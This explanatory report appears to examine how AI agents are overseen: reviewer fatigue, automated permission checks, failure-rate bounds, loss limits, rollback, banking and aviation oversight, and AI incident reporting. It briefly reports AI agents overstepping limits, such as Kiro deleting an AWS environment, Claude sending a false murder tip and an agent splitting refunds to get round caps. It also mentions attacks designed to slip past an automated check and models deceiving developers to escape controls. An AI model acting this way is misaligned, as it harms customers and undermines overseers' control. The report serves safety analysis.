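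An organisation can also review a sample of an agent's work afterwards. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes correcting single outputs in real time from "systemic" oversight, in which people look for patterns across many decisions and change the system. Sampling suits systemic oversight because some problems, such as unequal treatment of two groups, may not be visible in any single case.

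Random checks by a human reviewer are more likely to catch common faults than rare ones. If a fault affects a share *q* of decisions, and a reviewer checks *n* of them at random and recognises the fault with probability *d*, the chance of finding it at least once is 1 − (1 − *q* × *d*)ⁿ. Suppose the fault affects 1 percent of decisions and the reviewer recognises it half the time. Checking 100 decisions gives a 39 percent chance of finding it, and checking 500 gives 92 percent. But if an agent takes one disastrous action in 10,000, a reviewer who checks 500 actions has at most a 5 percent chance of seeing it. These checks also happen after the agent has acted, too late to prevent the harm.

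Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. This is the most useful of the remedies because it measures reviewers' attention rather than guessing at it. Anthropic's experiment did much the same thing. An employer who got such results would learn that reviewers need a break after 50 requests, and also that even fresh reviewers miss 83 percent of planted dangers, so it would be better to stop counting the reviewers' approvals as a safeguard.

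The planted errors have to resemble real ones. If they are all crude, reviewers will learn to spot crude errors and the employer will overestimate how well they catch subtle ones. An employer can misuse the scores to rank or dismiss staff, a surveillance risk that Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. Reviewers who fear a bad score may protect themselves by rejecting good work, so the employer should count wrongful rejections too.

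The last remedy is to let software do most of the checking. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that a human tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that the automated check had allowed. Requiring both to approve would therefore have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6 percent, and the other 110 dangerous commands would still have got through.

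People also did worse on the commands that the software missed. They stopped 137 of the 937 commands that the software caught, about 15 percent, but only six of the 116 that it missed, about 5 percent. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some commands were hard for both to catch, in which case a person and a program are not fully independent layers of protection.

The automated check's success rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. But the 89 percent applies to clearly dangerous commands, and Anthropic did not report how many safe commands the check would have blocked in that experiment. The check initially missed 12 percent of the attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed to get past it, and 7 percent after Anthropic improved it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test in which automated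 permission systems missed some overreach when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous.

The evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and a model graded the harm. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. Dividing the work this way is sensible if the automated check leaves people few enough decisions to examine each one properly.

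### What the law means by meaningful involvement

European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. An organisation cannot avoid the rule just by having someone sign off on the result. Under the British test, a review is meaningful only if the reviewer has real authority and understanding.

The EU's Court of Justice has held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even though the lender formally decides. The judgment concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores, and is one of two that *Better Together* credits with linking fairness to human intervention.

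Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the person overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, and override or reverse them, according to Mitchell and colleagues. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that Article 14 also requires awareness of automation bias. Awareness alone may achieve little, since the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed a model just as readily after a warning that it could lead them to discriminate.

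These tests mostly concern the reviewer's position and abilities, so a reviewer with full authority who catches one planted danger in seven would satisfy much of the legal wording while protecting few people. Gaube and colleagues propose a tougher standard, under which oversight is effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe. An organisation could provide evidence of this by recording how many planted errors its reviewers catch and how often they are right to overrule the system.

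The practical remedies for approval fatigue are also hard to reconcile with the law. An agent that asks for approval only before irreversible steps might refuse a loan on its own, because a refusal can be reversed. But the decision is significant, and the applicant may have a right to human involvement. Reviewing only a sample of decisions also fails the British test, which applies to every decision. Agents make the problem harder because they take many steps before anything that looks like a decision. If an agent chooses which of an applicant's documents to read and then drafts a refusal, a manager who checks only the draft may never learn that a payslip the agent treated as missing was in the file.

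## What a clean record proves, and how limits and stops carry over to AI agents

An organisation that cannot rely on its reviewers may cite the system's record instead. Before 28 August 2023, Britain's flight-plan software had processed more than 15 million plans without causing a delay, according to NATS. Such a record is evidence of reliability, but it is weaker evidence than most people would guess, and weaker still for an AI agent whose model and tools keep changing. An organisation can also limit the damage from a failure without knowing how often failures happen.

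### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time it runs. The chance that it gets through *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take the highest plausible *p* to be the value at which this chance is 5 percent. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is called the rule of three.

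For 15 million flight plans, the bound is 2 failures in 10 million. The software handled about 3 million plans a year, so its record was compatible with 0.6 failures a year, or one every 20 months.

The bound is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make some of these side effects look more common than they are.

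Small tests prove much less. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) tested robot skills in exams of 100 runs each and counted how often the robot had to abort for safety. A skill with no aborts in 100 runs could still have an abort rate of up to 3.6 percent, by a slightly stricter calculation than the rule of three. A skill with a true abort rate of 1 percent has a 37 percent chance of a perfect score. A developer who tests three such skills has about a 75 percent chance of seeing at least one perfect score.

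### Why an agent's record expires

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that the system stays the same and that future inputs resemble past ones.

Repeated trials on the same subject are often not independent. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* reports no harmful reactions among young children who received the varnish several times. A child who tolerates it once will probably tolerate it again, so the researchers calculated the bound for three degrees of correlation, from none to complete. If the correlation is complete, only the number of children counts. In the same way, we may learn little more from 1,000 runs of an agent on the same ten tasks than from ten runs.

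Errors also come in clusters. In *Explain Your Code* (2026), an AI examiner questioned 247 students about programs they had submitted. Students filed 23 grade appeals, and 13 of those came from one recurring error.

A new version of a system also needs its own record. If the version of the flight-plan software that failed had handled only 6 million of the 15 million plans, the bound on its failures would be 1.5 a year instead of 0.6.

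Agents change far more often. Within a month, a company may switch to a newer model, edit the instructions or connect another tool. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent's surroundings also change, as other people move databases and alter data formats. The paper recommends retesting agents over time because their reliability can decline unnoticed.

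A reasonable compromise is for a company to rerun a fixed set of tests after each change to its agent, and to restart the count only when the model changes or the agent gains a new power. Restarting after every change would prevent the agent from ever building up a long record, but a count that never restarts would include evidence about software the company no longer runs.

### One failure in a billion hours

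The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) advises aircraft manufacturers on how rare each kind of failure must be. No clean record could show that a system meets these numerical targets.

| Severity of the failure | Highest acceptable frequency per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Minor | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | About 1 in a billion |

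Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", which on this scale made it acceptable up to 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic failure.

The one-in-a-billion limit dates back to Concorde. British regulators wanted all catastrophic system failures together to happen no more than once in 10 million flight hours. Checking the total was impractical, so they assumed there were at most 100 possible failures of this kind and allowed each to happen once in a billion flight hours. The number is therefore partly a convention, and the FAA doesn't let manufacturers rely on it alone. No single fault may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault is, and a calculation that meets the limit is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

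Showing a failure rate of one in a billion per hour would take 3 billion clean hours by the rule of three, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait about 114,000 years on average for the first failure with ten copies running continuously, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

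Fixing bugs during testing does not help enough. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from an experiment in which programmers removed one bug after another. For one program, they calculated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

They did find an exception for slow systems. If a program receives one input a month and testers can simulate each input in a tenth of a second, the test takes 16 days. This exception may not cover AI agents that make few decisions, because someone has to judge whether each answer is right, which can take much longer than producing it, and the simulated cases have to resemble the real ones.

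The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems can be impossible or impractical, so it lets manufacturers rely partly on a disciplined design process. Engineers write down what each part must do, check that the design does it and make sure a fault in one part cannot spread. This process is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody wrote the rules it follows, but much easier to apply to the software around the model, such as a payment system that rejects any refund above a set amount.

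Aviation's record shows that heavily automated systems can be very safe. Airlines had 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, according to the airline association IATA (2026). Eight were fatal, and 394 people on board died. Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024* reports one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights over the five years to 2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million in 2012 to 2016. These figures cover accidents from every cause, so they do not measure the effect of automation alone. They also reflect trained crews, maintenance and decades of accident investigation, which an AI agent does not gain by being automated.

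### How small errors add up

An agent's task can take dozens of steps, and one bad step may spoil the result. If each step succeeds with probability *s*, errors are independent, and nobody corrects them, the chance of completing *k* steps without an error is *s*ᵏ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

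An agent that is right 99 percent of the time at each step finishes a 50-step task correctly only about 61 percent of the time. Real agents often notice a failed step and try again. If the agent caught and corrected half of its errors, the figure would rise to about 78 percent. Errors can be linked, as when an agent misreads the request at the start and then carries out the other 49 steps correctly, but on the wrong account.

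Retrying makes harmful tasks easier to complete too. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines tests of whether an agent can carry out a dangerous task, such as setting up its own computing infrastructure. Suppose the task has four stages and the agent fails all ten test attempts at each. The estimated risk that it completes the task then stays below 1 percent for 169 attempts if every failure sends it back to the beginning, but for only ten if it keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent does no better in real use than in the test, which the test cannot check.

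### Measuring whether agents are consistent

Most published scores give a model's average success rate. Rabanser and colleagues tested whether the same agent would succeed again on the same task. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of two sets of tasks. One set required web research and work with files, and the other simulated customer service for an airline.

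The consistency score for each task was (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04.

Consistency was low for all models. Overall reliability, which also covered sensitivity to changed conditions and the models' ability to judge their chances of success, improved only slightly over 24 months. It improved more in customer service than in open-ended research. Most models coped well when the researchers made tools fail, but some did worse when the same instructions were reworded. The most common rule violation in customer service was an incorrect charge or refund.

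The customer service results rest on only 26 tasks, because 24 of the original 50 contained errors. The study also used only one way of connecting the models to their tools, and a language model judged the breaches. Its finding about consistency is still useful, because an average hides inconsistency. But consistency alone is not enough, because a system that made the same mistake every time, as Robodebt's software did, would also score 1.

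Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, found a similar gap in more recent tests. They gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. The average for those five fell to 85.8 percent when a model had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question, so they sometimes missed questions they were able to answer.

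Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so it probably exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use. Almost three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Each question also needed only one answer, whereas an agent has to get a series of actions right.

How consistent an agent needs to be depends on how its output is used. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time may make a useful assistant but could be unacceptable working alone. The lower standard for an assistant is justified only if someone actually checks its work.

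*ANI-Gamut* (2026) suggests that, for agents that configure computer networks, the chance of damaging an existing service should be around 1 in 100,000. Raising such an agent's success rate from 95 to 97 percent would still leave it far from ready. The study counts damage separately from success because an agent can set up a new service perfectly and break an old one in the process. By the rule of three, showing that an agent meets the damage target would take about 300,000 runs without damage.

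### Putting a ceiling on the loss

Few companies can run 300,000 realistic tests after every update, so they also need to decide how large a loss they will accept from a failure. Where the loss from each action can be counted, the largest total loss is the loss per action times the number of actions per hour times the hours until someone stops the system.

If an agent can make up to 50 refunds an hour of up to £200 each, and staff can stop it within 15 minutes, the largest possible loss is £200 × 50 × 0.25 = £2,500. The same calculation works for fixed rules and statistical models, because it does not depend on why the refunds are wrong.

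If the payment system only counts refunds per hour, the agent could make all 50 in the first minute and lose £10,000 before anyone reacts. Spacing the refunds at least 72 seconds apart would keep the loss close to £2,500. If ten copies of the agent each have their own limit, the possible loss is ten times as large, so the copies should share a single limit.

The time it takes to stop a system includes the time it takes to notice a problem. If nobody looks at the refunds for 12 hours overnight, the loss could reach £120,000. A limit on total refunds, say £5,000 a day, restricts the loss even when nobody is watching. Citigroup's London desk had no such limit on whole baskets of shares.

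These have to be hard limits outside the agent, not instructions to it. An agent might still split a £1,000 refund into five smaller ones to satisfy a customer, so the payment system needs a limit for each customer as well. Narrow permissions can remove whole types of loss, for example by allowing refunds only to the card used for the original payment.

A single action can do so much damage that the rate of actions and the reaction time hardly matter. Deleting a database may take a second, which is too fast for any kill switch. For such actions, the organisation has to withhold permission, require approval or make sure it can restore the data.

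### Undoing the damage

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state. It requires a copy made before the agent acted and stored where the agent cannot change it. An organisation can restore a file this way, but it cannot recall an email that a customer has read.

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) tests software that detects an agent's harmful actions and guides the agent to repair them. A developer writes rules in ordinary language, each naming the tool that triggers a check, the harm to look for and the repair. For example, after the agent runs some code, a rule might have it check whether a copy of a sensitive file has ended up in an unprotected folder. If so, the agent deletes the copy and ends its original task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

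The researchers gave risky tasks to agents that wrote code, did household jobs in a simulator or used a web browser.

| Type of agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Future repeats blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 | 122 of 122 reversible ones | 535 |
| Household simulator | 143 | 143 | 134 | 138 |
| Web browser | 47 | 44 | 43 | 43 |

Detection took 7 to 12 seconds on average, and repair took another 11 to 26. With refunds 72 seconds apart, a system this fast could stop the agent after one bad refund, cutting the largest loss from £2,500 to £200.

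But the repair figures for code cover only 122 of the 567 incidents. The researchers treated the other 445 as irreversible, including those in which the agent posted sensitive files online. In those 445 cases, the system could at best prevent a repeat. This supports spending more effort on permissions than on repair wherever an agent can publish or delete things.

The researchers also wrote the rules for types of harm they already knew were in the tests, an advantage they would lack in real use. When a language model wrote the rules instead, detection ranged from 85 percent for code to 96 percent for household tasks. Some of its repairs were impossible, such as restoring a file that no longer existed. The agent that caused each incident also judged whether one had happened, so a single misunderstanding could make both the work and the check fail, which is known as a common-cause failure.

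The system raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks. By the rule of three, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 3.5 percent, even if the tasks were independent. Checking made safe tasks take about 40 percent longer.

### Starting small and keeping a fallback

In a staged release, an organisation gives an agent a small share of the work and increases it only if the results are good. This limits the damage from unforeseen faults, including those no rule covers. Rabanser and colleagues recommend setting minimum standards for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its pilot.

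The rule of three gives a rough length for a stage. A company that will tolerate at most one serious error in 1,000 requests needs about 3,000 requests without one. If it receives 10,000 requests a month and gives the agent a tenth of them, this takes three months. By then the company may want to switch to a newer model, so it has to weigh the better model against the evidence it would lose. Some faults appear only at full scale, for example when thousands of agents query the same database at once.

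*Explain Your Code* describes a gradual introduction of this kind. Most students had a graded examination on two exercises, instead of the three they would have had with an immediate launch. No one reviewed a grade before the system recorded it, but students could appeal to teaching assistants, who read the transcript and the code. When the assistants found the recurring error, they corrected it for every affected student. They could do this because they had the records and a grade is easy to change. Appeals like these protect people better than Robodebt's did, because one successful complaint also helps those who never complained.

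The examiner also had a second model as a fallback and needed it for only 3 of 2,192 calls, though an error in the instructions both models shared would affect both. Butler and Finelli had similar doubts about backup programs written by separate teams, because nobody could show that the programs' faults were independent.

If the fallback is human, the organisation needs enough trained staff for the work that cannot wait. NATS's manual fallback could handle less than a tenth of the normal load. A company that replaces its refund team with an agent could work out how many urgent refunds it receives on a busy day, keep enough people to process them, and give those people regular practice.

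### Where limits and stops fail

The loss formula works only for harms that can be measured. A company can cap refunds in pounds, but it has no comparable unit for a false accusation or a leaked medical record. Limiting the number of messages an agent sends would not have stopped Claude's false murder tip, because the tip was a single message. For harms like these, it is better to restrict what the agent can see and whom it can contact.

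Limits can also miss small harms that add up. If an agent wrongly refuses thousands of £20 claims, no single decision looks alarming, and the company's accounts show a saving. A limit on payouts cannot catch this, so someone has to check a sample of refusals against what the customers were owed.

Stopping an agent can leave a task half done. Suppose an agent is moving a customer to a new phone contract, and staff halt it after it cancels the old contract but before it starts the new one. The customer then has no phone service, even though the kill switch worked. Similarly, stopping Amazon's Kiro after it deleted the environment but before it finished the rebuild could have prolonged the outage. A stop can also affect people outside the organisation, as when the trading halts of August 2015 left other traders without prices they needed.

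Designers can reduce this problem by changing the order of the steps. If the agent starts the new contract before cancelling the old one, a halt leaves the customer with two contracts, which costs money but keeps the phone working. Many databases can also group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. This does not work across separate companies, because one firm's database cannot undo a booking in another's.

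For longer tasks, the organisation can define safe stopping points and have the agent record what it has finished. The kill switch can then offer an immediate halt for an agent that is causing harm and a halt at the next safe point for one that is only behaving oddly. After either kind of halt, staff also need a list of unfinished tasks. Once AIR has repaired the damage, it ends the agent's original task, so a person or another agent still has to complete the work.

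## Independent checking and incident reporting: which rules reach AI agents

A company that tests its own agent and sets its own limits can overlook the same weakness for years, as Citigroup did in London. Banking and aviation both use reviewers who have less to gain from a favourable finding. Since 2011, American regulators have expected banks to have their models reviewed by staff who did not build them. Aviation lets people report their own mistakes in confidence, and its accident investigators work separately from the regulator. So far, only parts of these approaches apply to AI agents.

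### How American banks check their models

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

Under SR 11-7, a bank kept an inventory of its models that listed the purpose and known limits of each. Before the bank relied on a model, people who had not built it validated it. For a model that scored loan applicants, they would check whether the design made sense, whether the past customers in the data resembled the new applicants, and whether predictions matched results. If the model gave applicants an 85 percent chance of repaying and only 78 of every 100 did, the bank would have to correct or replace the model. The bank continued monitoring after launch, because a model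 built in good years may fail in a recession.

The guidance called the principle behind all this "effective challenge", meaning that the people who question a model need expertise, independence and enough influence to get it changed. In several earlier failures, the people who saw the problem lacked one of these. The Boeing employees who knew about the slow simulator response were experts but were not independent of the company. The lawyers who questioned Robodebt in 2014 were right about the law but could not stop the scheme.

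SR 11-7 was formally only guidance, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that it was in effect a rule (American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, 2026).

### What the regulators relaxed in 2026

The three regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, keeps the inventory, validation, effective challenge and monitoring, but examiners will no longer criticise a bank merely for not following the guidance. They can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

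SR 26-2 is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It lets the timing of reviews depend on the model, whereas SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year. It also gives more weight to how rigorous a validation is than to where the validators sit in the organisation. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete if it tells the people concerned about the model's limitations and adds controls such as closer monitoring.

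This flexibility seems reasonable for a small bank with a few simple models, which gains little from an elaborate annual review. But validators often have to tell a profitable department to stop using a model. They probably won some of those arguments by warning that examiners would object, and that warning is now less persuasive.

The guidance's definition of a model also leaves out simple arithmetic and fixed-rule software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The guidance would probably not have covered Robodebt's averaging, even if a bank had used it.

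The most important change for agents is a footnote that excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". An agent that can freeze an account is therefore excluded, even though a model that only estimates the chance of fraud is covered. The footnote does not permit banks to use agents without checks, but it leaves each bank to choose suitable controls under its general risk management. A standard written for models that stay the same for a year would fit agents badly. Still, banks lost a framework they could have adapted and got nothing specific in return, which is American Banker's main criticism.

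The regulators promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including agents. In May, Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) still described the request as a plan. By early December there was no public sign that the regulators had issued it.

### What bank examiners have started to ask

Without waiting for new guidance, regulators had begun asking about AI in routine bank examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State regulators supervise about 79 percent of American banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

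On 4 November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework that deals mainly with generative and agentic AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The framework's central idea is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however simple or advanced the technology. A basic rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

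This is a better starting point for agents than the definition in SR 26-2, because it is based on what a system can do. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the details. Before using an agent, and after any major change to it, a bank may record which data and systems the agent can reach, what it may do and when a person must step in. The bank may also monitor for rare events that could do serious harm, which an average success rate would hide. For riskier uses, it may test whether it can suspend the agent and keep working without it.

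The OCC's framework creates no new requirements for banks. An examiner may ask whether a bank has tested its kill switch, but the framework does not require the test. A bank that wants a good examination still has some reason to prepare an answer. The OCC expects to update the document regularly. It says it prepared the text with the help of AI and that a person reviewed and approved it.

### Britain's Mills Review

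Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published a review of AI in consumer finance on 6 July 2026. The review, led by Sheldon Mills, made seven recommendations. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) sets out the review's conclusions on agents.

The review argues that validating general-purpose models once is not enough, because their performance can drift and they may answer similar questions differently. Firms will need to keep checking both the model and the system around it. Mills expects firms to automate routine or easily reversed tasks first and keep stronger controls on valuable ones. He doubts that full autonomy would suit current British regulation or public opinion.

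Mills also warns that if many banks build agents on the same model, an outage or a bad update could affect all of them at once, and regulators may not know how many banks depend on it. No bank's own validators could foresee such a common-cause failure, because they know only their own bank's systems. Mills therefore wants the FCA to develop its own ability to test models instead of relying on what firms and suppliers report.

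It is also unclear who pays when a customer's agent makes a costly mistake. According to the review, a firm unsure of the answer is likely to ask a person to confirm every step. People readily approve requests from coding agents, so those confirmations might do more to protect the firm from blame than the customer from loss. Mills recommends a framework that establishes whom an agent acts for, what it may do and who is liable, with records of its actions.

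The Mills review recommends keeping Britain's rules on senior managers, which make named individuals personally responsible for their part of a firm. None of the firms Mills consulted argued for changing these rules, though many wanted to know what would count as reasonable steps for a manager whose department relies on AI agents. Personal responsibility gives managers a reason to ask awkward questions before a launch. But Mills can only make recommendations, and the FCA has yet to decide how its existing rules apply to agents.

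### How aviation learns from mistakes and accidents

Bank validators mostly examine models before they fail. Aviation also has two ways of learning from failures, and both can lead to changes on aircraft that have had no problems.

The first is confidential reporting of mistakes and near misses. In the United States, pilots, controllers and others can report them to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA. NASA staff remove names from the reports and look for patterns. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will normally not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, 2025) describes the system as a model for finance.

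Such a report can lead to a fix for everyone. Suppose six crews from different airlines each misread the same approach chart and notice in time. Each airline might treat its own case as one pilot's mistake. NASA receives all six reports and can alert the FAA, and the publisher can change the chart.

Gupta and colleagues credit this system with contributing to a 95 percent fall in commercial aviation deaths over two decades. Its effect is hard to separate from that of better aircraft and training, and the system began in 1976, long before that period. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports also cannot show how often a problem occurs, and they are most useful for discovering problems nobody had thought to count.

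The second way is independent investigation. The NTSB investigates accidents but does not write aviation's rules, so it can criticise the FAA without having to defend its own earlier decisions. After the 737 MAX crashes, it questioned the assumptions about pilots that the FAA had accepted. The NTSB can only recommend changes, but the FAA can then issue an airworthiness directive, which requires every operator of the affected aircraft to correct the problem.

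### The A320 software rollback

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from the pilots. It diverted to Tampa, and at least 15 people went to hospital. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer running a recent version of its software. On 28 November Airbus told airlines that about 6,000 aircraft might need work, and the European regulator ordered operators to correct the problem before the next normal flight.

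Most of the aircraft only needed the previous version of the software reinstalled, which took a few hours. Some older aircraft needed new hardware. By 1 December, Airbus reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the correction.

The order came 29 days after a single flight on which nobody died. After the Lion Air crash, by contrast, the FAA told pilots how to respond to MCAS but left the software in place. The A320 correction was quick because Airbus knew which aircraft had the affected version, an earlier version was available, and a regulator could ground the aircraft. It did not need a confidential report, since an injury on an airliner is hard to hide.

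If customers reach a faulty AI model over the internet, its developer could switch them all to the previous version within minutes. But customers may have written instructions and set permissions for the newer model, so the older one could fail in new ways. Developers also can't recall a model that people have downloaded and run on their own computers. No regulator has a list of which companies use which version, or what their agents are allowed to do.

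### Which AI incidents companies must report

European and Californian law now require reports of some AI incidents. The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk systems, which include many used in lending and welfare, and for the most capable general-purpose models. Amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, so the duties for those systems will have little practical effect until late 2027.

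| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, most capable general-purpose models | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The system's supplier | The model's developer | The model's developer |
| What counts | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | Serious incidents | Catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, and some deception of the developer |
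| Deadline | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Start | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 |

These duties would probably not have required anyone to report Claude's false murder tip or Kiro's deletion of an AWS environment, because neither caused harm of the kind listed. Anthropic disclosed its cases voluntarily. California's rule on deception comes closest to covering a near miss, because it can apply before anyone is hurt. But it applies only when a model deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

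The rules for general-purpose models also depend on how much computing power went into training. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is among the most capable, while California's threshold is 10²⁶. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that a developer can make a smaller model more capable by giving it more computing time for each answer, or by connecting it to tools and a lasting memory. That is how companies turn a model into an agent, so a threshold based on training can miss the step that makes the model able to do damage.

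Technology is less of an obstacle to keeping better records. Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting models in use and found that 15 could rely on technology already in commercial production. But that rating holds only if the company running the model cooperates, and a reporting law has to work even when a company would rather not report.

Financial regulators often receive incident reports in confidence, so other firms never learn from them. Gupta and colleagues propose an international database to which only regulators would contribute. It would record AI-driven trades that moved a price by more than 5 percent or pushed trading volume more than 20 percent above or below its 30-day average. It would leave out dates and times to protect firms' secrets.

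Pooling incident reports is a good idea for AI agents. If a fault harms one customer a year at each of 300 companies, each company sees one odd case, while a shared database would hold 300 similar ones. Leaving out the dates would lose much of this benefit. If agents at 40 banks fail on the day a supplier updates a model, the shared date is the best clue to the cause. The test of the design used 2,999 invented incidents, so it shows how an analyst might sort reports but not whether regulators would supply them or whether the patterns would be real.

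### Should a report count against the company that makes it?

Companies have a reason not to report a failure if the report becomes evidence against them. One proposal is for regulators to promise not to use a company's own report to punish it, as aviation regulators do for pilots, in return for learning about the problem early.

Aviation's protection for people who report incidents covers only individuals who made an honest mistake that did not end in an accident. An AI law would mostly protect companies, which may have profited from the risk they took. Without exceptions, a developer could report a dangerous shortcut and keep taking it. Strong protection can also let serious misconduct go unpunished. In Australia, prosecutors could not use what officials had told anti-corruption investigators about Robodebt.

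A sensible compromise would protect a company's report of an incident but not the conduct behind it. A regulator could not fine a company for reporting a near miss, but could fine it for hiding one or failing to correct the cause. People harmed by an agent could still sue, using the underlying records. Engineers and other employees should have their own protection, because they often know about a problem before the company decides whether it counts as an incident.

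### Evaluators inside AI companies

Even a generous reporting scheme depends on someone noticing the problem. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access to the company much like its employees' access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

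The comparison is fair as far as access goes. METR staff working inside a company can ask about a test that nobody wrote up, or look through records that an outsider would not know existed. They are also more independent than the Boeing employees who approved work for the FAA, because the developer doesn't employ them.

METR's staff have much less power than bank examiners, however. Examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, and their agency can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice. METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it. Its staff are more like accident investigators, who can recommend changes but not order them, though the NTSB can also demand evidence by law. But METR can tell the public what it finds, while bank examiners' reports on individual banks are confidential.

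Redactions reduce that advantage. Some are justified, such as those that hide how to break into a system, but readers cannot tell whether a missing passage contained a security detail or an embarrassing result. METR could help by stating in each report how much Anthropic removed and whether it would change the conclusions. A regulator with access to the full text would be a stronger check.

Six people at a developer also cannot see most of what agents do. They might find that a model tends to work around restrictions, but they would not know that a bank had given it permission to move money, or that an online shop had switched off its approval step. The developer's customers make those decisions, and examiners like the OCC's are better placed to check them.

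### Where the comparison with aviation breaks down

Airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft, so an incident on one A320 can reveal a fault in all the others with the same software. Two companies using the same AI model, however, may give it different instructions, tools and data. A fault in the model may affect both companies, but a mistake in the permissions one company sets affects only that company. An incident report is therefore of little use unless it records the agent's instructions, what it could access and which controls were on, as well as the model.

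Harm from agents can also be harder to notice than an aircraft crash. A person whose insurance claim an agent wrongly refuses may assume that the policy did not cover it. The Dutch parents and the recipients of Robodebt letters at least knew that the government was demanding money, and it still took years to establish that the system was at fault. California lets both developers and members of the public report incidents, which is useful, but people can report only what they recognise. Regulators would learn more about widespread small harms from sample checks and from patterns in complaints and appeals.

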